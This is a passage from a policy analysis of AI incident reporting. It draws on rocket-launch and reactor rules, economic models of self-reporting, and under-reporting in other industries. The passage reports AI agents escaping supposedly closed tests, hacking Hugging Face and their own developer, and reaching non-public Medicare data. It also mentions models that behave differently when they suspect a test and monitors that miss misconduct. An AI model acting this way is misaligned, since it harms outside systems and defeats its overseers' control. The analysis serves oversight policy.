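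Holds also delay more launches as launches become more frequent. SpaceX wants to launch Starship up to 76 times a year from Cape Canaveral in Florida. At that rate, a hold as long as the one after Flight 12 would delay about eleven launches, and the company would have a much stronger reason to ask for an early return to flight.

### Companies that investigate themselves

GAO counted 50 mishaps in 433 commercial launches between 2000 and mid-January 2023, about 12 percent. Half happened in the last three years of that period. None killed or seriously injured a member of the public, although one killed a crew member. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, led the investigation of the fatal mishap. The FAA was in charge of the other 49 investigations and let the company investigate itself every time.

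FAA officials told GAO that they lacked the staff to lead the investigations themselves. They said launch vehicles differ so much that investigations by agency staff would take 10 to 20 times as long. The FAA still attends meetings, sees test results and can order a company to look further. In one case it made a company examine why it had used a part that was not qualified for flight. One launch company called the FAA's review of its final report perfunctory, because officials had already followed the investigation throughout.

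GAO reviewed 40 reports, all completed before the FAA made identifying the underlying cause mandatory in 2021, and found that their main weakness was in explaining the failures. Some identified what broke but not why, and one gave only a structural failure as the cause. If a company replaces a faulty part but doesn't change the process that produced it, the failure may recur. In 2020 the FAA hired the Aerospace Corporation, an independent research centre, to review some investigations. In one case, the company's report had named two direct causes, but the reviewers found problems with its basic development processes. Two separate NASA investigations also reached broader conclusions than the companies had.

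FAA officials also told GAO that they did not believe any company had failed to report a rule violation it discovered during an investigation. This is weak evidence, because the officials would not know about a violation that a company had hidden.

GAO asked the FAA to evaluate its investigation process and to set criteria for deciding when a company may investigate itself. By September 2025 the FAA had completed the evaluation and updated its procedures for returning to flight, but GAO still considered the request for criteria open. The FAA had pointed out that its regulations authorise companies to lead investigations, but had not explained when it would decide against letting them.

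Outsiders can do little to check the results. ProPublica obtained SpaceX's reports on Flights 7, 8 and 9, but the FAA had blacked out most of each one after letting SpaceX object to the release of information the company considered proprietary. The redacted parts included SpaceX's estimates of where the debris had fallen.

### What an AI rule could borrow

The two systems differ most in their triggers and in how the hold ends.

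| | Reactor that exceeds a safety limit | Rocket after a mishap |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measured quantity passes a limit in the licence | Any of nine outcomes, including a launch that does not go as planned |
| Default | The reactor stays shut until the NRC authorises a restart | The company must make corrections first, unless the FAA approves an earlier flight |
| Duration | No fixed limit | No fixed limit; 43 to 141 days in the decided Starship cases above |
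| Independence | The operator reviews the cause and the NRC decides on the restart | The company investigates under FAA supervision |

AI has no agreed safety limit comparable to the pressure limit in a reactor. Lawmakers can measure the computation used to train a model, but this is a better indicator of the model's size than of whether it will stray from its task. A score on a safety test is closer to what an authority wants to know. But whereas the pressure in a reactor doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking it, a model may behave differently if it takes the situation for a simulation.

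An authority could still set some limits that are clearly either met or broken. For example, a developer might state before a test that its agents cannot reach the live internet, and network records would show if one did. The nuclear rules suggest matching the response to the type of failure. If a required monitor is out of service, the developer would stop the affected work or use an approved substitute. If the monitor was running but missed an agent's misconduct, the developer would report and review the failure. If an agent reached a real system from a supposedly closed test, the developer would need the authority's permission to restart. This would reserve the strictest response for events that should be rare and are fairly easy to confirm.

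The authority could also allow early restarts for AI, as the FAA does for spaceflight, if the controls that protect outsiders had not failed. An agent that stopped working because of an ordinary software bug could then restart before engineers found every cause. This exception would have covered few of the best-known incidents of 2026, because the controls had failed in most of them. For example, the machines in Anthropic's supposedly closed tests had access to the internet. The authority would also have to approve the list of critical controls in advance, since a developer would otherwise be tempted to leave off the one that had just failed.

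Shutting down a nuclear facility can increase risk. A plant that reprocesses used fuel does not have to shut down after exceeding a safety limit if a shutdown would further reduce the margin of safety. Another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations makes a similar exception where stopping would increase the risk to the public or workers. A reactor still needs working equipment to remove the remaining heat after it shuts down.

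Whether an AI system can be stopped safely depends on what it is doing. A developer can usually pause a training run without endangering anyone, because it can save the model and continue later. But switching off an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave doctors without the information they need. The developer should decide before deployment how such an agent can hand over its work, and the rule should allow time for the handover but not let the agent take on new tasks in the meantime.

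Regulators in both industries rely heavily on the company's own account of what went wrong, which would be riskier for AI. Tourists and airline passengers filmed Starship's debris, and SpaceX used some of their videos to trace where it fell. Nobody outside an AI company is likely to see an agent's mistake during an internal test. An AI authority would therefore need direct access to the developer's records, and it could follow the FAA in hiring its own independent reviewer.

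## Why a developer gains from delay

When an AI developer finds an anomaly in its own logs, people outside the company may not know about it, so the developer largely chooses when to tell them. Silence can help a company that is preparing a product launch, for example. But if a victim, a journalist or a researcher finds out in the meantime, the developer has to explain both the anomaly and its silence. A hold makes reporting more burdensome, and it can give developers a reason to stay silent if silence lets them avoid the hold. If the hold applies whether or not they report, it can leave their incentive to report intact.

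### The daily choice between reporting and silence

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let *b* be the developer's gain from one more day of silence, and *q* the chance that outsiders discover the anomaly that day. Reporting now costs the developer *R*. If outsiders discover the anomaly first, the cost is *F*. *R* and *F* both cover lost business, legal fees, fines and any delay the authority imposes.

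A developer that reports today pays R. If it waits a day and then reports, it gains b, but it pays F with probability q and R with probability 1 − q. On average, waiting therefore costs qF + (1 − q)R − b. This is less than R when

b > q(F − R).

A developer gains from another day of silence when the benefit exceeds the chance of discovery multiplied by the extra cost of discovery. The table shows three cases in millions of dollars, with a 20-day hold that costs the developer $1 million a day.

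| Case | q | R | F | q(F − R) | b | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 1% | 5 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.3 | Report |
| Hold only for developers that report | 1% | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.3 | Delay |
| Hold for all developers, however the anomaly comes to light | 1% | 25 | 70 | 0.45 | 0.3 | Report |

A reporting developer faces the same hold in the second and third cases. The hold discourages reporting only to the extent that silent developers escape it, and reporting can be the better choice even if they face only part of it. With these numbers, reporting is better once a silent developer that outsiders expose can expect to face more than a quarter of the hold (five days).

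Reporting would also remain the better choice if a hold applied only to developers who report and lasted less than 15 days. The authority's speed therefore affects whether it receives reports. Developers will report if they expect an answer in ten days, but not if a backlog extends the wait to three weeks.

In the model, the developer cares only about money, is indifferent to risk and knows all four quantities, which stay the same from day to day. A developer that prefers to wait today will therefore prefer to wait tomorrow, and will never report voluntarily. With a 1 percent daily chance of discovery, it has about an even chance of keeping the behaviour secret for 69 days.

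In practice, the quantities change. If the cost of reporting rises with each day of lateness, even a small increase matters, because a developer that reports tomorrow is almost certain to pay it. In the second case, an extra cost of about $51,000 per day late would be enough to make reporting today the better choice.

A launch date has the opposite effect, because it concentrates the benefit of silence in a few days. Suppose there is no hold, and a developer will miss a launch ten days away if it reports. The chance that outsiders discover the anomaly before then is just under 10 percent. If the launch is worth more than about $5 million, the developer gains more by staying silent, even though reporting would be the better choice on an ordinary day.

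The developer's calculation also leaves out the harm that delay does to others. Until the developer reports, victims cannot repair their systems, and other developers cannot check whether their own models do the same thing. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, and similarly finds that the supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. Tsoy's analysis covers investment, not reporting, but the incentive to report could easily be weaker still, since much of the benefit of a report goes to rivals.

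### A smaller fine for those who report

The standard economic theory of self-reporting comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose an authority detects a violation with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *s*. A company that doesn't report its violation pays *ps* on average. If it reports, it pays a smaller fine *r* for certain, and the authority does not examine it. The company will therefore report if *r* is no more than *ps*. With a 20 percent chance of detection and a fine of 10, the expected fine is 2, so companies will report if the fine for doing so is just under 2.

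The 80 percent discount for reporting a violation hardly weakens deterrence, because a company that breaks the law expects to pay about 2 with or without it. A company that would gain 1.5 from a violation therefore refrains in both cases. A company that would gain 3 commits the violation in both cases, but reports it only if there is a discount.

Self-reporting also saves the authority work. Suppose that 30 out of 100 companies have broken a rule and the authority examines one company in five. Without self-reporting, it examines 20 companies. If the 30 violators confess, it needs to examine only a fifth of the other 70, or 14. A violator that stays silent still faces a 20 percent chance of detection.

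A hold undermines this arrangement because it acts like an additional fine on those who report. If the hold costs 3, a company will not report even if reporters pay no fine, because it expects silence to cost only 2. If the authority imposes the same hold on violators it catches, the expected cost of silence rises only to 2.6, since four out of five are never caught. The hold on a caught violator would have to cost 15, five times as much, to cancel the effect of the hold on reporters.

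An equal hold was enough in the daily model because outsiders eventually discover every secret in that model, but it will not be enough if many AI incidents stay hidden for good. Existing fines would add little deterrence. With the same 20 percent chance of detection, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would mean an expected fine of $200,000, a fifth of the cost of one day of the hold in the table.

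Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why some people stay silent in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small given the real chance of detection. Some people underestimate that chance or the fine, and others don't realise they have broken a rule. Some know from their own circumstances that the authority is unlikely to catch them.

Private knowledge of this kind is a particular problem with AI. A developer that holds the only record of an anomaly might estimate a 5 percent chance of detection. Its expected fine for staying silent would then be 0.5, so it would stay silent rather than report and pay a fine of 1.9. The authority could cut the fine for reporters to just under 0.5, but companies with a higher chance of detection would also pay the lower fine and so be deterred less.

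The theory gives more support to early reporting when the authority knows about the harm but not who caused it. A confession then spares the authority the whole investigation, and Kaplow and Shavell argue for a larger reduction in the penalty when the police have little evidence. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, when it knew about the intrusion but not whose agents were responsible. By this logic, a developer that came forward immediately would deserve more leniency than one that waited until investigators had almost traced the agents.

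The theory may also understate the case for lenient treatment. It deals mainly with punishing harmful acts cheaply, and only a footnote mentions that an early report of a toxic spill can help limit the damage. The main purpose of reporting an AI anomaly is to provide early information. Many anomalies also involve no violation, so the authority could impose no fine on prompt reporters and punish only failure to report.

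### The incentive not to look

A developer can also avoid a duty to report by never finding out what its models did. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to test their products for risks. Without a duty to disclose, a company that tests will advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. Under a duty, it must publish both, so testing is worth less to the company and fewer companies do it.

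Suppose, as an invented example, that a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company earns 16 if customers know it is safe, 4 if they know it is dangerous and 9 if they know nobody has tested it. Under a duty to disclose, a company that tests earns 10 on average, only 1 more than a company that doesn't.

Without the duty, a company with a bad result can pretend it never tested. Customers are slightly suspicious of silence, so suppose a silent company earns 8. A company that tests is equally likely to get a good result and earn 16, or to hide a bad one and earn 8. Its average is 12, which is 4 more than it would earn without testing. If the test costs 3, the company will run it without the duty but not with it.

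Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what companies already know, while voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more. But companies still hide bad news under the voluntary system, so its advantage is that customers hear more good news. That advantage is a poor reason to make reports of AI anomalies voluntary, because the authority mainly needs the bad news. The effect of mandatory reporting on testing is a more serious concern, since a developer that must report whatever its monitors catch has less reason to pay for good ones.

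The effect disappears in the model if the company must compensate customers for all harm, however careful it was. Customers then no longer care whether a product is risky, and a duty to disclose does not affect whether companies test. A rule that made only careless companies pay would not have this result. Even full compensation would probably help less with AI, because the victims in the model are the company's customers, whereas the best-known victims of 2026 were outsiders. If a spam filter stops a false tip, there is little harm to compensate, but the developer may still fear the regulator's response.

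The problem would also disappear if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies test, but it seldom knows enough to do so. Polinsky and Shavell cite a US rule that requires bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. A minimum standard for monitoring AI agents would probably have similar gaps, but it could still prevent the worst neglect, such as running a hacking test with no monitor.

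#### When an investigation creates evidence

Looking for problems can also make a company easier to catch. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a costly review in which the Coors Brewing Company found that beer spilled during brewing released illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. Coors told the state of Colorado, which then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the violations without the company's work. Lawyers warned that such an audit could leave a "paper trail" or show prosecutors where to look.

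Pfaff and Sanchirico show why ordinary fines do not solve this problem. In an invented example, a leak causes harm of 10. The regulator has a 50 percent chance of detecting it if the company has investigated, because an investigation leaves documents, but only 20 percent if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at 20 so that the expected fine for a company that has found the leak equals the harm, which gives the company the right incentive to repair it.

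A company that hasn't investigated then expects a fine of only 4. If investigating costs 1 and the repair costs 6, society would gain from spending 7 to prevent harm of 10, but the company would lose because it expects to pay only 4 if it doesn't investigate. If the repair would cost 12, more than the harm, investigating would only raise the company's expected fine from 4 to 10.

A search of an AI developer's old logs can have the same result. Anthropic searched its transcripts and found the false police tip and the visa applications, which no one outside the company had linked to it. The police and the White House then publicly criticised Anthropic. Another developer could conclude that it is safer not to search, though there is no evidence that any has.

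This incentive disappears if investigating does not make detection more likely, or if the authority can tell which companies have investigated and can impose a suitably higher fine on those that have not. Fixing a problem without a special investigation carries no such penalty, so the argument is weakest for anomalies that staff notice during ordinary work.

Developers also have their own reasons to monitor their models. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked OpenAI itself in July, as well as Hugging Face. A company whose agents may attack its own systems would be foolish to stop monitoring them, even if it had to report what it found.

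Both leading developers began looking back through their records in 2026, but only after the attack on Hugging Face became public. An OpenAI executive told an Australian inquiry in October that the company was reviewing tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Both companies might be less thorough in a year when outsiders are not searching for the same incidents and each discovery could start a hold.

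### What outsiders can infer from silence

In theory, customers should take a company's silence as a sign of a bad record. Suppose they know that ten developers have each counted their incidents. The developer with the fewest publishes its figure to stand out. Customers then think worse of the other nine, so the one with the next fewest publishes too, and this continues until only the developer with the most incidents is still silent. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

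Disclosure is often incomplete in practice. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how hidden differences in quality affect AI markets, notes that sellers have reasons to disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and make important facts harder to understand. Polinsky and Shavell identify another obstacle, especially relevant to AI, which is that outsiders cannot tell a company that is hiding something from one that never looked. A developer that is hiding an incident and one with poor monitoring can both truthfully say that they have announced no incidents.

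Outsiders also find it hard to judge how much a developer would lose by disclosing. In the model in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), only the company knows how much it will lose, or even gain. Outsiders' uncertainty can lead companies to disclose bad news systematically. For instance, a developer with a minor embarrassment may publish it so that people don't suspect something worse. Anthropic stressed in October that its latest cases were much less severe than the earlier ones. That would fit this reasoning, but other explanations fit just as well.

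The press plays an important part in recent models of AI developers. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), a developer can pay extra to make a safe product, users decide whether to adopt it, and the media investigate developers and tell users what they find. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a regulator that can either trust developers or verify their work before release. In the daily model, a more active press would make discovery more likely, and a developer would lose more from discovery if users abandoned unsafe developers.

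But the developers in these two models choose how safely to work, not when to report an anomaly. The models therefore can't predict how long a developer will wait, or how a hold would change its decision. The daily model covers timing but treats the company as one decision-maker with a single aim. In a real company, the engineer who finds the anomaly, the lawyer who reads the draft report and the executive planning a launch may want different things.

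### Motives inside the company

The best-documented reason for delay is that developers want to finish investigating first. OpenAI learnt in August 2026 that one of its models had gained access to non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June, but finished its own investigation before telling the Australian government on 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October inquiry that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted its initial responses "fell short".

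Careful investigation is a plausible reason for delay, because a company that rushes out a wrong account will have to correct it, as Anthropic did after July. It is also the most flattering reason, because it implies that the company's fault was being too thorough. Companies rarely volunteer that they stayed quiet to protect a launch, so careful investigation is probably the real motive less often than the public record suggests. WYSO reports that some outside researchers claim OpenAI knew about further incidents and kept quiet. OpenAI did not respond to the broadcaster's request for comment, and the report does not give a motive.

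#### Lawyers and trade secrets

Fear of creating evidence is well documented in other fields, but less so among AI developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, says that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers to limit liability. Companies then suppress investigators' findings because they could prove negligence, which prevents others from learning from them. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance, and the study says there is no reason AI should be different. That inference is reasonable, but no public account of the 2026 incidents shows a lawyer delaying a report.

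Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what would protect a developer from legal or reputational consequences if it disclosed a risk before it had a fix. If someone were harmed in the meantime, the report would prove that the developer had known about the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore want the developer to announce the problem and the fix together, which would suit the company but leave other people exposed until the fix was ready.

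Protecting trade secrets is another likely motive. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Its example comes from international efforts to verify compliance with the biological weapons ban. A full incident report on an unreleased AI model could be just as sensitive.

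This fear may be exaggerated, at least for confidential reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) examines the risks to companies of describing the models they use internally, and concludes that most are minimal or manageable with existing practices. Reputation is the hardest to protect, because even a reader who keeps the report confidential may think badly of how a developer uses its models.

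#### Share offerings and competition

The financial pressure on developers is well documented, but its effect on reporting is not. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, possibly by the end of the year, at valuations that could reach trillions of dollars. It also describes OpenAI researchers rushing to solve a famous mathematical problem after hearing rumours that Anthropic had already done so. Staff working at that pace may be reluctant to stop to file a report, and managers would have even more reason to avoid a hold.

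The effect on an offering of this size could easily outweigh the other costs in the daily model. A company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion if its valuation falls by 0.1 percent, which is twenty times the cost of discovery in the first case. But investors who buy shares and then learn that the company hid an incident will be angrier than those who knew beforehand, and some will sue. A planned offering therefore raises both the benefit of staying silent and the cost of being discovered.

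The events of autumn 2026 do not settle which effect is stronger. OpenAI found out about the Medicare breach while it was preparing its offering, and waited until September to report it. Two days after it told the government, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the offering would move to 2027, citing safety concerns. No evidence shows that the offering delayed the notice. Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed the visa applications less than three weeks before a photo caption in Hoefer's article, dated 27 October, described the company as having filed for its own offering.

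#### When odd behaviour becomes routine

Some delays may happen without anyone deciding to delay. Staff who see agents leave their tasks every week, usually without consequences, may start to treat it as normal. They may then fail to recognise a serious case, or assume that someone else has already reported it.

Odd behaviour has been common enough for developers to get used to it. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Familiarity could also explain OpenAI's weak response to its staff's concerns before the Hugging Face attack. But the staff may have been alarmed and had nobody with the authority to act, so it is a conjecture that familiarity caused the delay.

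It matters which explanation is right, because a fine would have little effect on a team that honestly saw nothing unusual. A clear trigger might help, since staff would have to check whether an agent had crossed a boundary, not whether its behaviour surprised them. A hold could make the habit worse, because a team that loses two weeks whenever it recognises an anomaly will have another reason to see the next one as ordinary.

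### Reputation, customers and staff

Delay can do a developer serious harm once it becomes public. The breach of the Medicare portal dominated Australian headlines, and the prime minister said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken so long to tell the government. Australia set up a task force and began considering further regulation, and Kwon flew in from the United States to apologise. Some of this would have followed even a prompt report, because an AI agent had entered a government system. Only the additional anger over the delay gives a developer a reason to report sooner, and it is hard to separate from the rest.

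Disclosure can also benefit a developer. SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that some cybersecurity experts thought OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face and the resulting publicity may have given Anthropic an opening to discuss its own mistakes. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A model's ability to hack a well-defended company embarrasses its developer, but it also advertises what the developer's models can do.

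If a rival's disclosure makes the next one less embarrassing, each developer has a reason to wait for another to report first. Reports would then reach the authority in clusters, when it was already busy.

Business customers could press developers to report sooner. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the companies that buy a model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A bank that builds a service on a developer's model has to answer to its own clients when an agent misbehaves, so it has good reason to require prompt notice in its contract. This pressure is weaker for anomalies found in training or internal tests, because no customer is using the model yet.

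Employees may do more than customers to make silence risky, because they know about incidents that outsiders can't see. If 500 employees know about an anomaly and each has a one in 50,000 chance of telling an outsider on any given day, the daily chance of a leak is about 1 percent, the figure in the table. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's warning was about the technology's general danger, not a hidden incident, but it shows that some staff are willing to criticise their employer publicly.

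Employees also have financial reasons to keep quiet, because many own shares that could lose value after a damaging report. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would gladly "burn my equity to the ground" to improve humanity's chances slightly. A company can't rely on all its employees to feel that way. It can reduce the risk of a leak by telling fewer people about an anomaly, but fewer people could then recognise the same fault elsewhere.

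Developers have the most to gain from reporting when the problem affects all of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that reporting systems may work better for risks that the reporters have a common interest in reducing. For example, if several developers use the same testing software, each benefits when another reports a fault in it. But a report that a model repeatedly deceives its developer would help rivals and the authority while mostly embarrassing the company that filed it. Under a rule with a hold, that company would also have to stop work.

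## How much goes unreported in other industries

A low number of incident reports can mean that few incidents happened or that people didn't report them, and the reports alone are not enough to tell which. Researchers in other industries have counted incidents themselves, for example by rereading patients' records, and compared their counts with what people reported. They often found that the official figures left out most incidents.

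An event can go unreported because staff do not notice it, do not recognise it as reportable, or do not tell the people responsible for reporting. Those people may also know about it and decide not to tell the authority. AI developers had problems at each of these points in 2026. Anthropic missed the false police tip, and OpenAI failed to act on staff concerns before the Hugging Face attack and gave late notice of the Medicare breach.

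### Side effects that doctors did not report

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on health workers to report suspected side effects voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured how many side effects went unreported. Researchers in those studies searched intensively for side effects in hospitals or general practices, then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

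Serious reactions were only somewhat more likely to be reported. In general practice, a median of 95 percent of all reactions and 80 percent of the more serious ones went unreported. In hospitals, the median was 95 percent even for serious reactions. Each figure comes from only five studies.

Even drug reactions that hospital staff could hardly overlook can go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of skin detach from the body. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases over six years, of which only 4 percent reached the national monitoring programme. Doctors surely miss many mild side effects, because a headache can have many causes, but that can't explain why so few of these cases were reported. Staff at one Australian hospital reported a much higher share of severe skin reactions, 71.6 percent in a sample of 81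 patients.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, a survey of 132 health workers, helps to distinguish those who noticed no suspected reactions from those who noticed them but didn't report them. The answers imply that 43 had never noticed one, 39 had reported every one they noticed, and 50 had noticed at least one without reporting it. The last figure is probably too low, since people tend to understate their own lapses. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update an earlier review that had strongly linked under-reporting to what health workers know and believe about reporting.

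### What hospitals missed and what they kept to themselves

The inspector general of the US health department has twice measured how much harm hospitals fail to record. In the more recent count, reviewers examined the records of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. They found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded each event.

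The hospitals gave information about 266 patient harm events and confirmed capturing 94 of them, or 35 percent, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). They had missed about half, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the remaining 16 percent were unclear. Ten years earlier, hospitals had missed 86 percent, so capture seems to have improved even if every unclear case counts as missed.

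Hospital staff often knew what had happened to the patient but didn't regard it as something to report. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that this was true of 61 percent of all harm events. Another 25 percent were events that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. HHS OIG's more recent review, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, often attributes the failure to capture events to narrow definitions of harm.

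Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had recorded internally, but they reported only five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. The inspector general thinks confusion about the rules was a likely cause. For example, one hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

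Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate. If they were a simple random sample, the true unreported share could plausibly be from about 40 to 85 percent. The inspector general also counted an event as unreported if the hospital didn't know whether it had told anyone, so hospitals may have told an authority about some of the ten.

The 2008 data suggest that failing to record events internally matters more than failing to pass them on to the state. States required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 events in that sample, and hospitals reported three. Most of the other 32 had never entered the hospitals' own systems, according to HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported*.

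### When the reporter is a company

Workplace injuries are a closer comparison for AI because the employer, not an individual doctor, has to record them. In 2008 the psychologists Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti studied 38 companies working on a large construction site in the north-western United States. A single insurance programme covered the site, so its medical claims gave a count independent of the companies' official injury logs. The logs showed about three injuries a year for every 100 workers. Another 11 should have been logged but were not, so about 78 percent of the injuries that belonged in the logs went unreported.

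Each injury had a medical claim, so somebody must have noticed it. The person who kept the log may not have been told about it, or may have left it out. The comparison doesn't show which happened, but a survey of 1,390 employees offers some evidence. Companies where employees rated the attitude to safety as poor left out 81 percent of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47 percent where employees rated it as good.

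Deliberate silence is easier to identify in cyberattacks. Amir, Levi and Livne studied 276 attacks on US public companies between 2010 and 2015 (summarised in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They classed 47 as withheld, meaning that the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. Companies disclosed another 143 no later than outsiders discovered them, and treated the remaining 86 as immaterial.

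The 47 cases make up 17 percent of the sample. The researchers could not count attacks that are still secret, so 17 percent is not the rate of concealment. They used the fall in share prices to estimate how much companies hide. In the month after an attack became known, shares fell by an average of 0.72 percent if the company had disclosed it and 3.56 percent if the company had withheld it.

The estimate assumes that a manager compares the loss from disclosing an attack with the loss from investors' suspicion if the company stays silent. If losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, an average of 0.72 percent implies a maximum of 1.44 percent. Managers withhold anything worse. A withheld attack costs 3.56 percent on average, so investors who see a probability *w* that a silent company is hiding one mark down its shares by *w* × 3.56 percent. Disclosure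 and silence cost the same when that markdown equals 1.44 percent, which happens when *w* is about 40 percent. If investors are less suspicious than that, the manager does better by staying silent.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that losses are evenly spread. It also assumes that the withheld attacks outsiders discovered resemble those that stayed secret. The larger price fall may partly be a punishment for concealment. In the 38 cases where companies published the cost of the damage, the researchers estimated that withholding was associated with a further fall of about 2.3 percent, though the small sample makes this uncertain. They also found that withheld attacks scored higher on a severity index based on the data stolen, which supports their conclusion that companies hide worse attacks, but the difference was modest (4.92 against 4.32 on a ten-point scale).

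Scrutiny and legal duties seem to reduce concealment without ending it. Companies that disclosed attacks were followed by an average of about 14 financial analysts, compared with ten for companies that withheld them. Companies incorporated in states that required them to notify the attorney general of certain breaches withheld 11.8 percent of the attacks in the sample, compared with 19 percent for other companies. The second difference is also statistically weak, and the two groups of companies may differ in other ways. But both findings fit the simple model of delay, in which a greater chance of discovery makes silence less attractive.

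### Three cases of concealment

#### The Shika reactor

Hokuriku Electric Power Company hid an accident at its Shika nuclear plant in Japan for nearly eight years. On 18 June 1999, while the reactor was out of service for an inspection, workers preparing for a test were closing valves connected to the control rods, which hold back the nuclear reaction. Three of the 89 rods slipped out of position and a chain reaction began. It lasted 15 minutes, according to World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2*, and hurt nobody. Ishikawa Prefecture's *第５回定期検査中に発生した臨界事故について*, the local government's record of the accident, adds that a relevant pressure alarm was out of use because of other work.

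The plant's manager decided not to tell the government about the accident, and the plant kept no records of it, according to White's *Shika-1 Uncontrolled Criticality Incident Cover-up*, an article for a Japanese anti-nuclear group. In November 2006, after revelations about mishandled data at hydroelectric dams, the regulator ordered power companies to search for past misconduct. Kobayashi's *ＢＷＲ臨界事故と日本の原子力安全文化* (2007), a paper for a Kyoto University seminar, reports that Hokuriku surveyed its technical staff and one employee confessed. A search limited to the plant's records would probably have missed the accident.

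Hokuriku announced the accident on 15 March 2007, and the government ordered it to shut down the reactor that day. The company had planned to restart its other reactor at Shika in May, but had to keep the whole plant offline, according to World Nuclear News' *High court overturns Shika 2 shutdown order*. Two more companies then admitted that control rods had slipped at their plants. By May, Kobayashi had counted ten such events at Japanese reactors of the same type. Officials said that sharing experience could have prevented the Shika accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Reactions to Shika 1 criticality*.

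#### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors began recalling cars in February 2014 because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM's engineers had known for about a decade that the switch turned too easily, but for years they treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they did not connect it with the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which confused colleagues who later tried to work out why only older cars were failing.

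An engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a crash found the change by comparing old and new switches. An inquiry commissioned by GM mainly blamed committees and departments that had failed to share information or take responsibility. GM had to report a known safety defect to the regulator within five working days. Federal prosecutors found that some staff understood the danger by spring 2012 but that GM did not tell the regulator until February 2014. GM paid a civil penalty of $35 million in 2014 and $900 million the next year to settle the criminal case. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

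#### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, GM's self-driving car company, told regulators about a collision within a day but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's managers knew this when they met officials the next day. They planned to let a video show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback at some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

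California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown officials the full video, but its written report to the federal road safety regulator had also omitted the dragging. The company later paid that regulator $1.5 million, and it paid a separate criminal fine of $500,000 for filing a false report. Its chief executive resigned, it dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Some of these consequences might have followed from the collision alone.

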